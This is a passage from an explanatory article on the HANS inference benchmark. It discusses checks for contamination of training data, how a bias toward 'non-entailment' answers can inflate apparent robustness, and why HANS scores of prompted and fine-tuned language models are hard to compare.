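HANS and the program that generates it have been public since 2019, and developers of language models collect much of their training text from the web, so a model may have been trained on the test pairs and their labels. Madaan and colleagues checked for this in their own networks' pretraining data. For each test pair, they calculated the share of its tokens that belong to a run of eight tokens also found in that data. They then compared a network's accuracy on the whole test set with its accuracy on the pairs with no such match.

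They found little or no HANS text. A large share of the MNLI and SNLI pairs matched at low thresholds, probably because the premises come from public sources, but this did not raise accuracy. The check covers only one developer's data, so it does not cover GPT-4 or Gemini. It also detects only copied wording. A model that had learned from descriptions of the 30 templates, or from newly generated pairs with other nouns and verbs, would pass the check, even though this training would raise its HANS score just as copied text would.

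### A low rate of "entailment" answers

Making a model label more pairs as non-entailment can make it look more robust, as happened with one method of debiasing BERT. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* gives two examples, both from adding Abstract Meaning Representations to the input. Abstract Meaning Representations are graphs that a parser derives from a sentence to show who did what to whom.

Min, Yang and Wein fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI pairs with the graphs written out as text after the sentences. The model scored 83% on MNLI and 47% on HANS, and it labeled 87% of all HANS pairs as non-entailment. These figures imply that it got about 84% of the non-entailed pairs right but only about 10% of the entailed ones. Its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs alone would suggest that it had overcome the heuristics, but its overall accuracy on HANS was below the 50% expected from random guessing.

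In the other experiment, Min, Yang and Wein asked GPT-4o to answer yes or no to whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Adding the graphs raised its HANS accuracy from 82% to 87% but lowered its MNLI accuracy from 91% to 75%. With the graphs, it gave 1,759 more negative answers on HANS and 2,274 more on the roughly 10,000 MNLI pairs. Most of the extra negative answers on HANS were correct, since a five-point rise there is about 1,500 pairs, but most of those on MNLI were wrong. The researchers conclude that the graphs exaggerate small differences between sentences, which helps on HANS because its non-entailed pairs differ from their premises in small ways.

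### Comparing prompted and fine-tuned models

HANS scores measure different things in prompted and fine-tuned models. A fine-tuned model's errors show what it learned from MNLI, while a prompted model's errors depend on its pretraining, its instruction tuning, the wording of the prompt and any examples in it. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, prompted without examples, got 84% of the entailed pairs and 59% of the non-entailed pairs right. After plain fine-tuning by Gao and colleagues, the closely related LLaMA 3.1 8B got 99.9% and 39%. The means are almost the same, 71.5% and 69.6%, and the main difference is that the model trained on MNLI predicts "entailment" more often.

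Fine-tuned models of different generations are also hard to compare when their training sets differ. RoBERTa-large, from 2019, averaged 75.9% on HANS in the study by Zhou and colleagues. That is higher than either plain fine-tuned model of Gao and colleagues, although one of them, LLaMA 3.1 8B, has more than 20 times as many weights as RoBERTa-large. But Zhou and colleagues trained on all of SNLI and MNLI, more than 900,000 pairs, while Gao and colleagues trained on 1,000. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the strongest models with HANS scores in these studies, are several generations behind the systems of late 2026.

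Madaan and colleagues tested three Llama 3.1 models and three Mistral models, none of them instruction-tuned, by having them choose among lettered answers. Without examples, the models did poorly on nearly all the NLI tests. A single example helped a great deal, and the benefit levelled off at around ten. Larger models did better on nearly every test. This may not contradict the inverse scaling that Yuan and colleagues report, because Madaan and colleagues compared overall accuracy, which a bias towards answering "entailment" affects much less than it affects accuracy on one half of HANS.

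They also examined 40 MNLI pairs that the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, got wrong, and found some ambiguity in every one. For one pair, 31 of 100 human annotators had chosen the same label as the model. They suggest comparing the probabilities a model gives the three labels with the proportion of people who choose each one. By this measure, larger models are closer to people, but still much further from them than two groups of people are from each other. In HANS, by contrast, few labels are in dispute.
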